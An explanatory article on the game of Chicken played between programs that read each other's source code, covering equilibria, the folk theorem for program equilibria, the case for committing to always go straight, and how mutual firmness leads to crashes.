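# Chicken between programs that read each other's source code: the pull of always standing firm and the result when everyone does it

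## Chicken, and what changes when programs read each other's code

Chicken is a two-player game from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight is the "chicken" and loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. Bertrand Russell likened Cold War nuclear brinkmanship to this contest. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove and use it to model two animals competing for a single piece of food or territory.

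In one variant of the game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code (the full text of its instructions) and then goes straight or swerves. Submitting a program that always goes straight is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. It wins if the other program responds by swerving, but if both players submit such a program, they crash.

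### The payoffs

Game theorists give each player a number, called a payoff, for each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. In Chicken, a player who goes straight while the other swerves wins and gets T, and the one who swerves gets S. Each player gets R if both swerve and P if they crash. The game is Chicken whenever T > R > S > P. The following table uses 3, 2, 1 and 0 for convenience, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

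| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, the players in effect divide a total payoff of 4 between them unless they crash, which destroys all of it.

The letters come from a more famous game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for temptation, reward, sucker's payoff and punishment. Players in that game either cooperate or defect, and the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so cooperating alone is worse than mutual defection. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same four numbers as the table above. The only difference is that the two lowest payoffs are swapped, with 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the lone cooperator.

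Because of that small exchange, a player's best move in Chicken depends on what the other player will do. Going straight is better than swerving if the other player swerves, and worse if the other player goes straight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player doesn't need to guess, because defecting does better whatever the other does (3 against 2 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if not).

### Why ordinary Chicken has no single answer

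An action is a best response to the other player's action if no alternative would give a higher payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions, one for each player, that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own action.

Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, or the reverse. In each, the player who swerves gets 1 and would get 0 by going straight, while the player who goes straight gets 3 and would get 2 by swerving. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by going straight. Nor is a crash, where both go straight, because either player could get 1 instead of 0 by swerving.

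There is a third equilibrium, in which both players leave the matter to chance. Let q be the probability that the other player goes straight. Going straight then pays (1−q)T + qP on average, and swerving pays (1−q)R + qS. A player is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which means

(1−q)(T−R) = q(S−P).

On the left is what going straight gains when the other player swerves, weighted by how likely that is. On the right is what it loses when the other player goes straight too. Solving for q gives the probability with which each player must go straight in equilibrium:

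p* = (T−R) / ((T−R) + (S−P)).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this is 1/(1+1), or one half. Each player's expected payoff is then 1.5, and they crash a quarter of the time. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the same result in another form. With P set to zero, each player swerves with probability S/(T+S−R), which is also one half for these payoffs.

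The game therefore has three equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no way to choose among them. Player 1 prefers the one with payoffs (3, 1), player 2 prefers the one with payoffs (1, 3), and the game is symmetric, so nothing in it favours either. The mixed equilibrium treats the players alike, but it gives each of them less than the 2 they would get if both swerved. Theorists who want a unique prediction need a further criterion. Biologists commonly use evolutionary stability, which a behaviour has if no rare alternative can displace it once a population has adopted it. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* notes that this criterion selects the mixed equilibrium in Chicken. That result is useful for a population of animals that cannot tell a territory's owner from an intruder, but it is less clearly a reason for two players who meet once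 to accept a one-in-four chance of a crash.

The gap matters even to someone who isn't playing. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a person who must choose which of several games Alice and Bob will play. Some of the games are different versions of Chicken, each with two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium. The right choice can depend on which equilibrium, if any, the person expects Alice and Bob to reach.

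### Submitting a program instead of an action

Player 1 may still have to guess what player 2 will do, even if it can read player 2's source code and see exactly how the program works.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define the setting in a form that fits Chicken as it stands. They begin with a base game, which has a set of actions and a payoff function u for each player. Then they fix a set of programs that the players may submit. Running program π with program π′ as its input produces an action, which they write run(π ‖ π′). If player 1 submits π₁ and player 2 submits π₂, the pair of actions is

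outcome(π₁, π₂) = (run(π₁ ‖ π₂), run(π₂ ‖ π₁)),

and each player receives whatever the base game pays for that pair. The whole thing is again a game in the ordinary sense, except that the players now choose programs. Duclaux and colleagues call it a program meta-game. "Program game" is the usual shorter name, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models, treats it as a synonym of "open-source game".

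A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed.

Here, "stays fixed" applies only to the text of the other program. If player 1 submits a different program, player 2's program reads the new text and may well act differently. In ordinary Chicken, a player who considers going straight instead of swerving can hold the other driver's action constant, but in the program game the player has to consider how the other program will react to the change. All the new equilibria arise because programs can react to each other's text. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, described choosing a program as choosing a response function that takes into account the opponent's full description, not merely the opponent's action.

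Every pure equilibrium of the base game survives in the program game, however. Duclaux and colleagues assume that players may always submit constant programs, which ignore their input and take the same action every time, so each player can submit the constant program for the equilibrium action. If programs may also randomise, the mixed equilibrium of Chicken survives too, because every program earns 1.5 against a program that flips a fair coin without looking at its input.

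#### Programs that never stop

This game needs to be defined carefully, because some pairs of programs never produce an action. Suppose each player submits a program that runs the other player's program and then does the opposite, which is always the best response in Chicken. The first program must run the second, which must run the first, and so on, so neither ever gets as far as choosing an action.

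Theorists have several ways of dealing with programs that might never stop. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) uses a programming language without loops, so every program stops. Howard imposed a time limit. Duclaux and colleagues allow only a set of programs in which each one, run on any other, stops and outputs an action. Rubinstein gave each player a default action, which takes effect if the program fails to produce a legitimate one. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) accepts either a guarantee of stopping or a default.

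This looks like housekeeping, but in Chicken a default can decide who wins. Take the two programs that each try to do the opposite of the other. If player 1's default is to go straight and player 2's is to swerve, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both defaults are to go straight, the same two programs crash. Rubinstein proved a general version of the favourable case: when the two default actions are themselves a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program whose action is a best response to the other program's action, whatever the other program is. He remarked that the need for a default shows how much the standard description of a game leaves out. (He also listed two drivers approaching a narrow bridge among the exercises for his readers, without giving an answer.)

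#### Where the idea came from

Howard credited the starting point to Ken Binmore, who proposed studying games between players who carry their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number is an integer that encodes a text, here the text of a program. Binmore's own analysis rejected cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Howard disagreed, and described a program called MIRROR that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. He imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. Each MIRROR scores 13 and each defector 9. Just before his paper went to print, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had obtained the same result in an unpublished article of 1984.

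A program such as MIRROR must compare its opponent's text with its own, and it is not obvious that a program can contain a complete copy of itself. Howard printed a program that does not need one. Its 37 lines of BASIC consist of eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and an end statement. The program checks the first half of its opponent against the stored lines, and the second half against the same lines with the word DATA in front of each. If everything matches, the opponent is a copy. Many later authors instead let each program read its own code, which Oesterheld notes makes no difference to the results.

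Rubinstein's 1998 book presented the setting as a "machine game". Tennenholtz gave the equilibrium its present name and traced the idea to John von Neumann, who had pointed out that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. All four, from McAfee to Tennenholtz, used some version of the program that cooperates with its copies.

### Four programs

Four simple programs are enough to see what happens in Chicken.

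- The firm program goes straight whatever the other program is.
- The always-swerve program swerves whatever the other program is.
- The responder goes straight against always-swerve and swerves against everything else.
- The matching program swerves if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise goes straight. It is MIRROR with the actions of Chicken.

None of these programs runs its opponent. The responder and the matching program only compare source code, so every pairing halts and no default is needed.

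Each entry in the next table is the payoff to a player who submits the program on the left when the other player submits the program at the top. The game is symmetric, so the other player's payoff is the entry with the two programs swapped.

| | Firm | Always-swerve | Responder | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always-swerve | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Responder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
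| Matching | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The best responses to each program are those with the highest payoff in its column. Against the firm program, the highest payoff is 1, from either always-swerve or the responder. Against always-swerve, every program except always-swerve itself gets 3. Against the responder, the firm program and the matching program do best, with 3 each. Against the matching program, the only best response is the matching program itself, which gets 2.

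A pair is an equilibrium if each program is among the best against the other. Three pairs pass:

- firm against always-swerve, which pays 3 and 1;
- firm against responder, which also pays 3 and 1;
- matching against matching, which pays 2 and 2.

Either player can have the firm program in each of the two unequal pairs, so there are five equilibria if swapping the players' roles counts as a separate equilibrium.

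Firm against always-swerve reproduces the old equilibrium of Chicken with programs. Firm against responder leads to the same actions, but the yielding player's program would have gone straight against an opponent sure to swerve. Matching against matching is a new equilibrium in which both players swerve, which is impossible in ordinary Chicken. It holds here because if one player submits any other program, even a copy with one extra space, the other player's program goes straight and the player who switched gets at most 1.

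Firm against firm is not an equilibrium, because both players get 0 and either could get 1 by switching to always-swerve or the responder. Responder against responder is not an equilibrium either. Both programs swerve and earn 2 each, but a player who expects to face the responder does better to submit the firm program and take 3.

The three pairs remain equilibria even if the players can submit any program at all, not just the four tested. In the unequal pairs, the winner already earns 3, the highest payoff in the game, and the yielding player already earns 1, the most anyone can earn against a program that always goes straight. In the remaining pair, both players submit the matching program. A player who switches to any other program faces an opponent that goes straight, and so can earn at most 1.

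The matching program does at least as well as the firm program in all four columns of the table, but this result depends on which opponents the table includes. If we add a program that swerves against the firm program and goes straight against everything else, the firm program gets 3 against it, while the matching program crashes and gets 0. How good a program is therefore depends on which programs the other player might submit, and the rules of the game do not determine that.

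### Which payoffs programs can sustain

Four programs produced two kinds of division, 3 to 1 and 2 to 2. With more elaborate programs the players can sustain many others, and Tennenholtz found exactly which. These depend on each player's security payoff, which is the most a player can guarantee itself when the other tries to keep its payoff low.

In Chicken this is S, the payoff for yielding alone. Suppose that player 2 wants only to keep player 1's payoff low. Player 2 can go straight, and then player 1 gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so 1 at most. Player 2 can do no worse damage than this, because player 1 can always swerve, which pays 1 if player 2 goes straight and 2 if player 2 swerves. Randomising does not help player 2 either, since any chance of swerving only raises what player 1 can expect from swerving. The argument uses nothing except the order R > S > P, so it holds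 for every version of Chicken. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma the same reasoning gives P, the payoff for mutual defection.)

Tennenholtz's result belongs to a family known as folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that was common knowledge among game theorists before anybody published it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it as an equivalence. A pair of payoffs is the result of some program equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold:

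- the payoffs are feasible, meaning that the players could produce them with some pair of strategies in the base game, each randomising independently if at all;
- they give each player at least the security payoff.

A player who expects less than 1 from the current pair of programs can switch to a program that always swerves and receive at least 1, so no pair that gives either player less than 1 is a program equilibrium. This rules out any pair that makes a crash certain, since both players would then receive 0.

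For the other direction Tennenholtz constructed a program that works for any target. Here is the version for Chicken with a target of 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Both players submit the same text:

1. If the other program's text differs from this one, go straight.
2. Otherwise, go straight if this program is playing for player 1, and swerve if it is playing for player 2.

When both players submit this program, player 1 wins and player 2 yields. If player 2 submits something else, player 1's program goes straight under the first instruction, and player 2 gets at most the 1 it already has. Player 1 has no reason to change because it already gets the highest payoff in the game. Replacing the second instruction with "otherwise, swerve" produces the matching program, with which both players get 2. In repeated games, a threat of this kind depends on the prospect of later rounds. Here, comparing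 the programs' texts makes the threat possible in a single round, although carrying it out can mean a crash for the program that makes it.

The second instruction may also call for a random choice. If player 1 goes straight with probability one half and player 2 always swerves, the expected payoffs are 2.5 and 1.5. Raising player 1's probability of going straight from 0 to 1 gives every division of the total payoff of 4 from 2–2 to 3–1, and exchanging the players' roles gives every division from 2–2 to 1–3. Each of these divisions is the outcome of a program equilibrium.

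Some much worse arrangements are also equilibria. If both programs go straight with the same probability x when they recognise each other, they crash with probability x² and each player's expected payoff is 2(1−x²). That payoff is at least 1 as long as x² is no more than one half. Two programs that crash half the time can therefore be in equilibrium, with 1 for each player, because a player who switched to a different program would face an opponent that goes straight and could get at most 1. The folk theorem excludes only outcomes so bad that a player would do better by always swerving.

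Ordinary Chicken had three equilibria. The program game keeps them and adds a continuum of others, including the fair outcome, which is not an equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, but it has no rule for choosing among them. The players now settle who yields by writing programs instead of choosing actions directly, but they must still do so before either has seen what the other wrote. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, observe that earlier work on program games focused on which equilibria exist and did not study what happens when the players fail to coordinate on one.

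The four-program table already contains such a failure. Suppose player 1 expects the equilibrium of firm against responder and submits the firm program, while player 2 expects the equilibrium of matching against matching and submits the matching program. Player 2's program reads player 1's code, which differs from its own, and goes straight. Player 1's program also goes straight, so each player gets 0, even though each program is part of an equilibrium.

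## The case for always standing firm

Against a program that always stands firm, the other side can do no better than swerve, and the firm program's owner then gets 3. Writers on nuclear deterrence first developed this argument for threats between states, and most of it carries over to programs that read each other's code.

### Binding oneself where the other side can see

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) treated most conflicts as bargaining, because what each side can get depends on what the other decides to do. By "winning" he meant doing well by one's own values, not beating the adversary. A player who wants to win at Chicken in this sense wants the payoff of 3 and doesn't care that the other player gets only 1.

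Schelling wrote that a threat has to be credible to work, and that its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. Suppose that before an ordinary game of Chicken, player 1 announces that it will go straight whatever happens. If player 2 also goes straight, player 1 gets 0 by going straight and 1 by swerving. Player 2 therefore has good reason to expect player 1 to swerve, and can ignore the announcement.

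Schelling's remedy was for the threatening side to commit itself in advance. A country can stretch a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, or stake its honour and prestige on responding, so that backing down would also harm it. It can also give the means of retaliation to whoever is most determined to use them, an idea Schelling found in proposals of his time for "nuclear sharing". Submitting the firm program is an extreme case of this last method, because the player hands the decision to a program that can take only one action.

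Whether the threat works also depends on its target. Schelling observed that an enemy without a tolerable way out will fight like a trapped animal. In Chicken the way out is to swerve, which is tolerable because S is higher than P. The enemy must also be able to weigh consequences, since threats often fail to control madmen and small children. For Chicken itself, Schelling advised leaving the other driver the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision, as quoted in Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken*.

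*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum post about the book, retells an example that comes even closer to the program game. Two people parachute separately into unfamiliar mountains, each with a map and a radio, and need to meet. One radio can transmit but not receive. Its owner broadcasts his position, says he can't hear replies, and sits down to wait. The other person has to do all the walking because he can't argue with someone who can't hear him. The firm program is in the same position, since its opponent can read it but nothing in the opponent's code can change what it does.

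### What source code adds

Outside the program game, a player has to persuade the other side that the commitment is real. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, writes that whether a threat is believable depends on whether carrying it out would suit the player's interests and whether the player has a reputation for carrying threats out. Neither helps an ordinary driver playing Chicken once, because the driver has no record and crashing is the worst result for both players.

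In Georgiou's "Hostage Situation", a variant of Chicken, a hostage-taker would rather fight to the death than surrender. He does better by being aggressive whatever the authorities do, so in the only equilibrium he is aggressive and they are passive. A player with the usual Chicken payoffs can't truthfully claim to have such preferences, but it can guarantee that it will act as if it had them by submitting the firm program.

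The other program can also check this commitment directly, because the code it reads is the code that will run. A driver who sees a steering wheel fly out of the other car's window may still wonder if there is a spare inside. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* lists credible commitment through code inspection among the things that ordinary games of this kind do not allow.

Some programs are much easier to check than others. No general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will go straight against every opponent, and even short programs can be hard to predict. Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot, a Prisoner's Dilemma program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects unless it finds one. It isn't obvious what two copies will do against each other, since each can cooperate only after proving that the other will. It took a theorem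 to establish that they cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

A program that always goes straight is easy to predict because it consists of a single instruction and never uses its input. An opponent reading its source code can see what it will do without first working out its own move. A program that goes straight only under certain conditions is harder to read, and its opponent may get the conditions wrong.

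The case for standing firm depends on the other program being able to read the firm program's code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, where a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. If that belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are back in the base game, and a program that always stands firm can't influence its opponent's choice.

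### When only one player can read

The argument is clearest when one player simply picks an action and the other reads it before responding. Nigel Howard, in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), studied games of this type, which he called metagames. (He is not the Howard who wrote MIRROR.) Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, explains that a metagame can be built from any game by replacing one player's actions with response rules, each of which assigns an action to everything the other player might do.

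Player 1 picks an action, and player 2, who reads player 1's choice, picks a rule for responding. Chicken has two actions, and player 2 can respond to each in two ways, so there are four possible rules. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| Player 2's rule | Player 1 swerves | Player 1 goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always swerve | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Always go straight | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Do the same as player 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
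| Do the opposite of player 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

"Do the opposite" gives player 2 the highest payoff in both columns. If player 1 swerves, player 2 gets 3, the same as from always going straight and more than from the other two rules. If player 1 goes straight, player 2 gets 1, the same as from always swerving and more than from the other two. Game theorists call such a rule weakly dominant because it is never worse than any alternative and is better than each one in at least one case. Player 2 can adopt it without predicting what player 1 will do.

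Player 1 can also work out that player 2 will do the opposite of whatever player 1 does. Player 1 would then get 1 by swerving and 3 by going straight, so player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves. Player 2 gets only 1, despite having more information. Howard concluded more generally that "to be rational in two-person games is usually to be a sucker".

A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, described the same result by saying that if you play Chicken with God, God loses, because he sees that you won't swerve and so he has to. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter by Steven Brams, finds that omniscience is a weakness in this way in six of the 78 basic types of game with two players and two actions each.

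Knowing player 1's choice helps player 2 if player 1 is unaware that its choice is being read. Suppose player 1 goes straight half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. By always doing the opposite, player 2 gets 3 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2, compared with 1.5 without the information. Player 2 loses this advantage only when player 1 knows that player 2 will read the choice and respond sensibly.

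The argument has a gap, because the table has another equilibrium, in which player 2 always goes straight and player 1 swerves. Player 2 then gets 3, and player 1 can't improve on 1, because going straight would cause a crash. The argument therefore assumes that player 2 won't use a weakly dominated rule. Always going straight never does better for player 2 than doing the opposite of what player 1 does, and it does worse if player 1 goes straight. But player 2 would have a reason to use that rule if it could convince player 1 in advance that it would ignore what it read.

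Howard's construction can be repeated to cover this possibility, by letting player 1 respond to player 2's rule. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) spells out the order of events that this second level takes for granted. One player announces a response rule, the other acts, and then the first player does what the rule requires. In Chicken, player 2 would now make the announcement, and player 1 would choose its best action in reply:

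- If player 2 announces "always swerve", player 1 goes straight and player 2 gets 1.
- If player 2 announces "do the opposite", player 1 again goes straight and player 2 gets 1.
- If player 2 announces "do the same", player 1 swerves, since going straight would mean a crash, and player 2 gets 2.
- If player 2 announces "always go straight", player 1 swerves and player 2 gets 3.

The rule that was weakly dominant when player 2 could only respond is now one of the two worst, and the firm program is the best. The advantage has switched players, but in both versions the winner goes straight unconditionally and the other player adapts.

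*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found the same pattern among learning algorithms. When two simple learners played Chicken repeatedly, one learned to go straight every time and the other to swerve every time. The study also tested algorithms that account for how their own behaviour affects what the opponent learns. In two examples, one of these learners mostly went straight and got its opponent to swerve almost every time. In one example, this was the learner with the higher "opponent learning rate", meaning that it modelled its opponent as adapting in larger steps. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that an algorithm can learn to stand firm without anyone programming it to.

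### When both programs can read

In the full program game, both players submit programs at the same time, and each program reads the other's source code. Neither player has an obvious claim to be the one who commits while the other responds. (Whether a program could somehow commit first is a separate, hard problem.) No program is dominant any more, so a player has to consider which programs the other might submit.

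Take the simplest case. The player is choosing between the firm program and the responder, the program that goes straight against always-swerve and swerves against everything else. It believes that the other player has made the same choice, and puts the probability of a firm program at q. The firm program gets P if it meets another firm program and T if it meets a responder. The responder gets S and R. Standing firm is therefore better when

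qP + (1−q)T > qS + (1−q)R,

which rearranges to

q < p*,

where p* is the probability of going straight in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. That number appears again because a responder swerves against both of the programs under consideration and a firm program goes straight against both. Choosing between the programs is then the same as choosing between the actions. With the usual payoffs p* is one half.

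| Chance that the other program is firm | Average payoff of the firm program | Average payoff of the responder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A player who thinks that one opponent in five will stand firm should stand firm too, even while expecting to crash one time in five, because the gains from the wins outweigh the losses from the crashes.

The threshold is higher if the alternative is a program that always swerves. Responders exploit such a program, so in this example it gets 1 against every opponent. The firm program averages 3(1−q), which is more than 1 when q is below two thirds.

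A program that always swerves gives both the firm program and the responder 3, so the chance of meeting one doesn't affect the choice between them. The matching program goes straight against everything except its own copies, so, like a firm opponent, it crashes into the firm program and gives the responder 1. A player therefore needs to estimate how likely the other program is to go straight when it reads the firm program's code.

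### The matching program and the exception program

The most obvious objection to always standing firm is that the matching program did at least as well as the firm program against every opponent in the four-program table. If those four programs were the only ones available, nobody would have a reason to prefer the firm program to the matching one.

But they aren't the only ones. In an example about scheduling a meeting, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program that demands its owner's favourite outcome from everyone except an opponent whose code makes the opposite demand unconditionally. The Chicken version is the extra program mentioned after the four-program table. This exception program swerves if the other program's code is literally "always go straight", and otherwise goes straight.

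A player might well expect to meet this program. As DiGiovanni and colleagues point out, it exploits programs that give in to its demand and avoids a clash with the program that never gives in. In Chicken it gets 3 against always-swerve and the responder, as the firm program does, but it gets 1 instead of 0 against a firm program. The next table compares it with three earlier programs. Each entry is the payoff to the player who submits the program on the left.

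| | Firm | Always-swerve | Responder | Matching | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Responder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Exception | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column changes the argument, because the firm program wins against the exception program, while the matching program crashes into it. The exception program goes straight against any code other than "always go straight", so the responder gets only 1 and two exception programs crash.

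The firm program and the matching program now each have one opponent against which they do better. If e is the chance of meeting the exception program and m is the chance of meeting the matching program, standing firm is better than matching when

e(T−P) > m(R−P),

or 3e > 2m with the usual payoffs. The firm program comes out ahead even if the two opponents are equally likely, because winning outright pays more than sharing.

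Suppose the player believes there is a 30% chance that the other program is firm, 30% that it is a responder, 20% that it is a matching program and 20% that it is an exception program. The firm program then does best of the programs considered so far, averaging 1.5 even though it crashes half the time. The responder and the matching program average 1.3 each, the exception program 1.2 and always-swerve 1. If the player instead rules out the exception program and gives the matching program a 40% chance, the firm program's average falls to 0.9 and the matching program's rises to 1.7. Whether the firm program is the best choice therefore depends on how likely the player thinks the other program is to yield to it.

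There is some reason to keep m low. Two people who write matching programs are unlikely to produce exactly the same text unless they agree on one or copy it from the same place, and if the texts differ, their programs will crash into each other. So m should be the chance of meeting the same file, which may be much smaller than the chance of meeting someone who had the same idea.

The exception program has a similar weakness, however, because it yields only to one particular text. A firm program with an added comment, or with the same instruction written differently, would behave identically but still crash into it. The firm program would be safer against an opponent that recognised any program certain to go straight, however it was written. The firm program at least has an obvious shortest version, so a player who hopes that others have made an exception for it should submit that version.

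One could also write an exception program for any other text. One such program might go straight against everything except the matching program, and another might yield only to programs containing a certain joke. If players could just as easily expect any of these, the firm program would have no special claim. Its advocates can reply that an exception for the firm program has a purpose that most of the others lack. Going straight against a firm program always causes a crash, so an opponent can gain by yielding to it. But a program containing the joke might swerve or go straight, so an opponent that always yields to it may be missing out on a payoff of 3.

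Even so, a player choosing between the firm program and the exception program should stand firm unless it thinks a firm opponent is more than three times as likely as an exception program. The exception program scores 1 more than the firm program against a firm opponent, 3 less against another exception program, and the same against the other programs discussed here. To estimate how likely each opponent is, the player has to guess how the other player has made the same estimate about it.

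## What happens when everyone stands firm

If both players accept the case for standing firm, both submit the firm program, so they crash and each gets 0. This pair of programs is not an equilibrium, but the players can end up with it without either of them miscalculating, because each controls only one program.

### A crash from false beliefs

The meeting-scheduling example in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* shows how this can happen. Two people each have an AI assistant agree on a time for them. The assistants choose from three slots, and the meeting happens only if both choose the same one. Player 1 likes slot 1 best and player 2 likes slot 2 best, but each would rather meet at any of these times than not at all. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

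| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Scheduling Game, as in Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both lose if neither does. The Scheduling Game is harsher when both give way. In Chicken they would get 2 each, but in the Scheduling Game they would miss each other, because player 1 would pick slot 2 and player 2 would pick slot 1.

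The assistants are programs that read each other's code. Player 1 expects player 2 to submit a program with two instructions:

1. If the other program is "always slot 1", choose slot 1.
2. Otherwise, choose slot 2.

This is the exception program in its original setting. Player 2 expects player 1 to use the mirror image, a program that chooses slot 1 unless it reads "always slot 2".

Given that expectation, player 1's best choice is "always slot 1". It triggers the exception, so the two meet at slot 1 and player 1 gets 3. Any other program faces an opponent that chooses slot 2, and the most it can get is 1. Player 1 therefore submits "always slot 1", and player 2, reasoning in the same way, submits "always slot 2". Neither program contains an exception, so one assistant picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and both players get 0.

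A player can have reason to stand firm without being certain which program the other has submitted. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 has submitted the exception program with probability c, and "always slot 2" otherwise. Submitting "always slot 1" then has an expected payoff of 3c. Every other program gives player 1 at most 1, because both possible opponents would choose slot 2 against it. Player 1 should therefore submit "always slot 1" whenever c is more than one third.

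The same reasoning works in Chicken. If the other program is either the exception program or the firm program, standing firm is the best choice when the chance of the exception program is above

(S−P) / (T−P),

which is also one third with the usual payoffs. Both players can therefore stand firm while each thinks a firm opponent almost twice as likely as one that will yield.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the result as a subjective equilibrium. Let βᵢ be player i's beliefs, a probability for each program that the other player j might submit. A pair of programs and a pair of beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player's program pᵢ gives the highest possible value of

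E[Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ)], with pⱼ drawn from βᵢ.

Each player does the best they can given their own beliefs. A Nash equilibrium also requires each program to be a best response to the program the other player actually submitted.

In the Scheduling Game, both players were right about the payoffs and about what each program would do on reading any other. If they were certain of their expectations, their only mistake about the programs was which one the other had submitted. They made that mistake because they were wrong about each other's beliefs. Player 1 expected player 2 to allow for an opponent that would never move, but player 2 expected player 1 to do so.

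Reading the code came too late to help. It showed that both players had been wrong, but by then neither program had an instruction for yielding. (DiGiovanni and colleagues' own remedy is to let programs renegotiate a failed outcome, for instance by moving the meeting to slot 3.)

The example proves that such a crash is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often to expect one, because DiGiovanni and colleagues chose the players' beliefs. With other beliefs, the same two players could have met at any of the three slots.

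### Choosing as if one moved first

A player might also reason their way into such beliefs. In ordinary Chicken, they might think: "The other driver is rational and knows that I am, so he will have predicted what I'm going to do. He'll swerve if I go straight and go straight if I swerve, so I get 3 by going straight and 1 by swerving."

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, discussed this reasoning in a reply to Edward McClennen. Both of them rejected it, because it has a player choose as if the other driver were going to see the move and respond, when in fact the two move together. If both drivers think this way, Gibbard wrote, they die in a head-on crash. McClennen blamed a standard assumption of game theory, that a rational player can expect a rational opponent to have predicted the choice. Gibbard defended the assumption and blamed a confusion between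 two sentences:

- If I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to.
- If I were to drive straight on, he would expect me to.

The first sentence is about evidence. A driver may be sure that he will do the rational thing and that the other driver has worked out what it is, without yet knowing it himself. If he later learns that he is going to drive straight on, he can infer that the other driver expects it. The second sentence is about what would happen if he chose one way or the other, and it doesn't follow from the first. If the rational thing is to swerve, the other driver expects a swerve, and driving straight on would surprise him.

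Gibbard compared this to doing a sum. Someone who is slow but reliable at arithmetic has won two prizes, of $58 and $67, and can collect the money only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Before adding up, he can truthfully think, "If I'm going to mark $130, the total is $130." But the total is $125 whatever he marks, so marking $130 because it is larger would be wishful thinking.

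He then set out the right and wrong tests for a strategy. The standard test asks whether any alternative would do better against the best reply to the strategy under consideration. The "silly" test, as Gibbard called it, lets the other player's reply change to suit each alternative. With the usual payoffs for Chicken, the tests compare these numbers:

| Action being tested | Its payoff against the best reply to it | The other action's payoff against that same reply | The other action's payoff against the best reply to *it* |
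| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Swerve | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Only going straight passes the silly test, which compares the first column of numbers with the last, while both actions pass the standard test, which compares the first column with the second. Gibbard's correction therefore removes a bad reason for going straight without requiring anyone to swerve, and the drivers have the same equilibria as before. A theory of rationality also can't settle the matter by recommending that both drivers go straight, because a driver who expected the other to follow that advice would do better to swerve.

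When programs read each other's code, part of the faulty reasoning becomes sound. If player 1 submits the firm program, player 2's program will read it and, if it is a responder, swerve. But player 2 chose that program before reading anything, so the choice couldn't be a response to player 1's submission. To be sure of winning with the firm program, player 1 would need to know that player 2 had submitted a program that yields to it.

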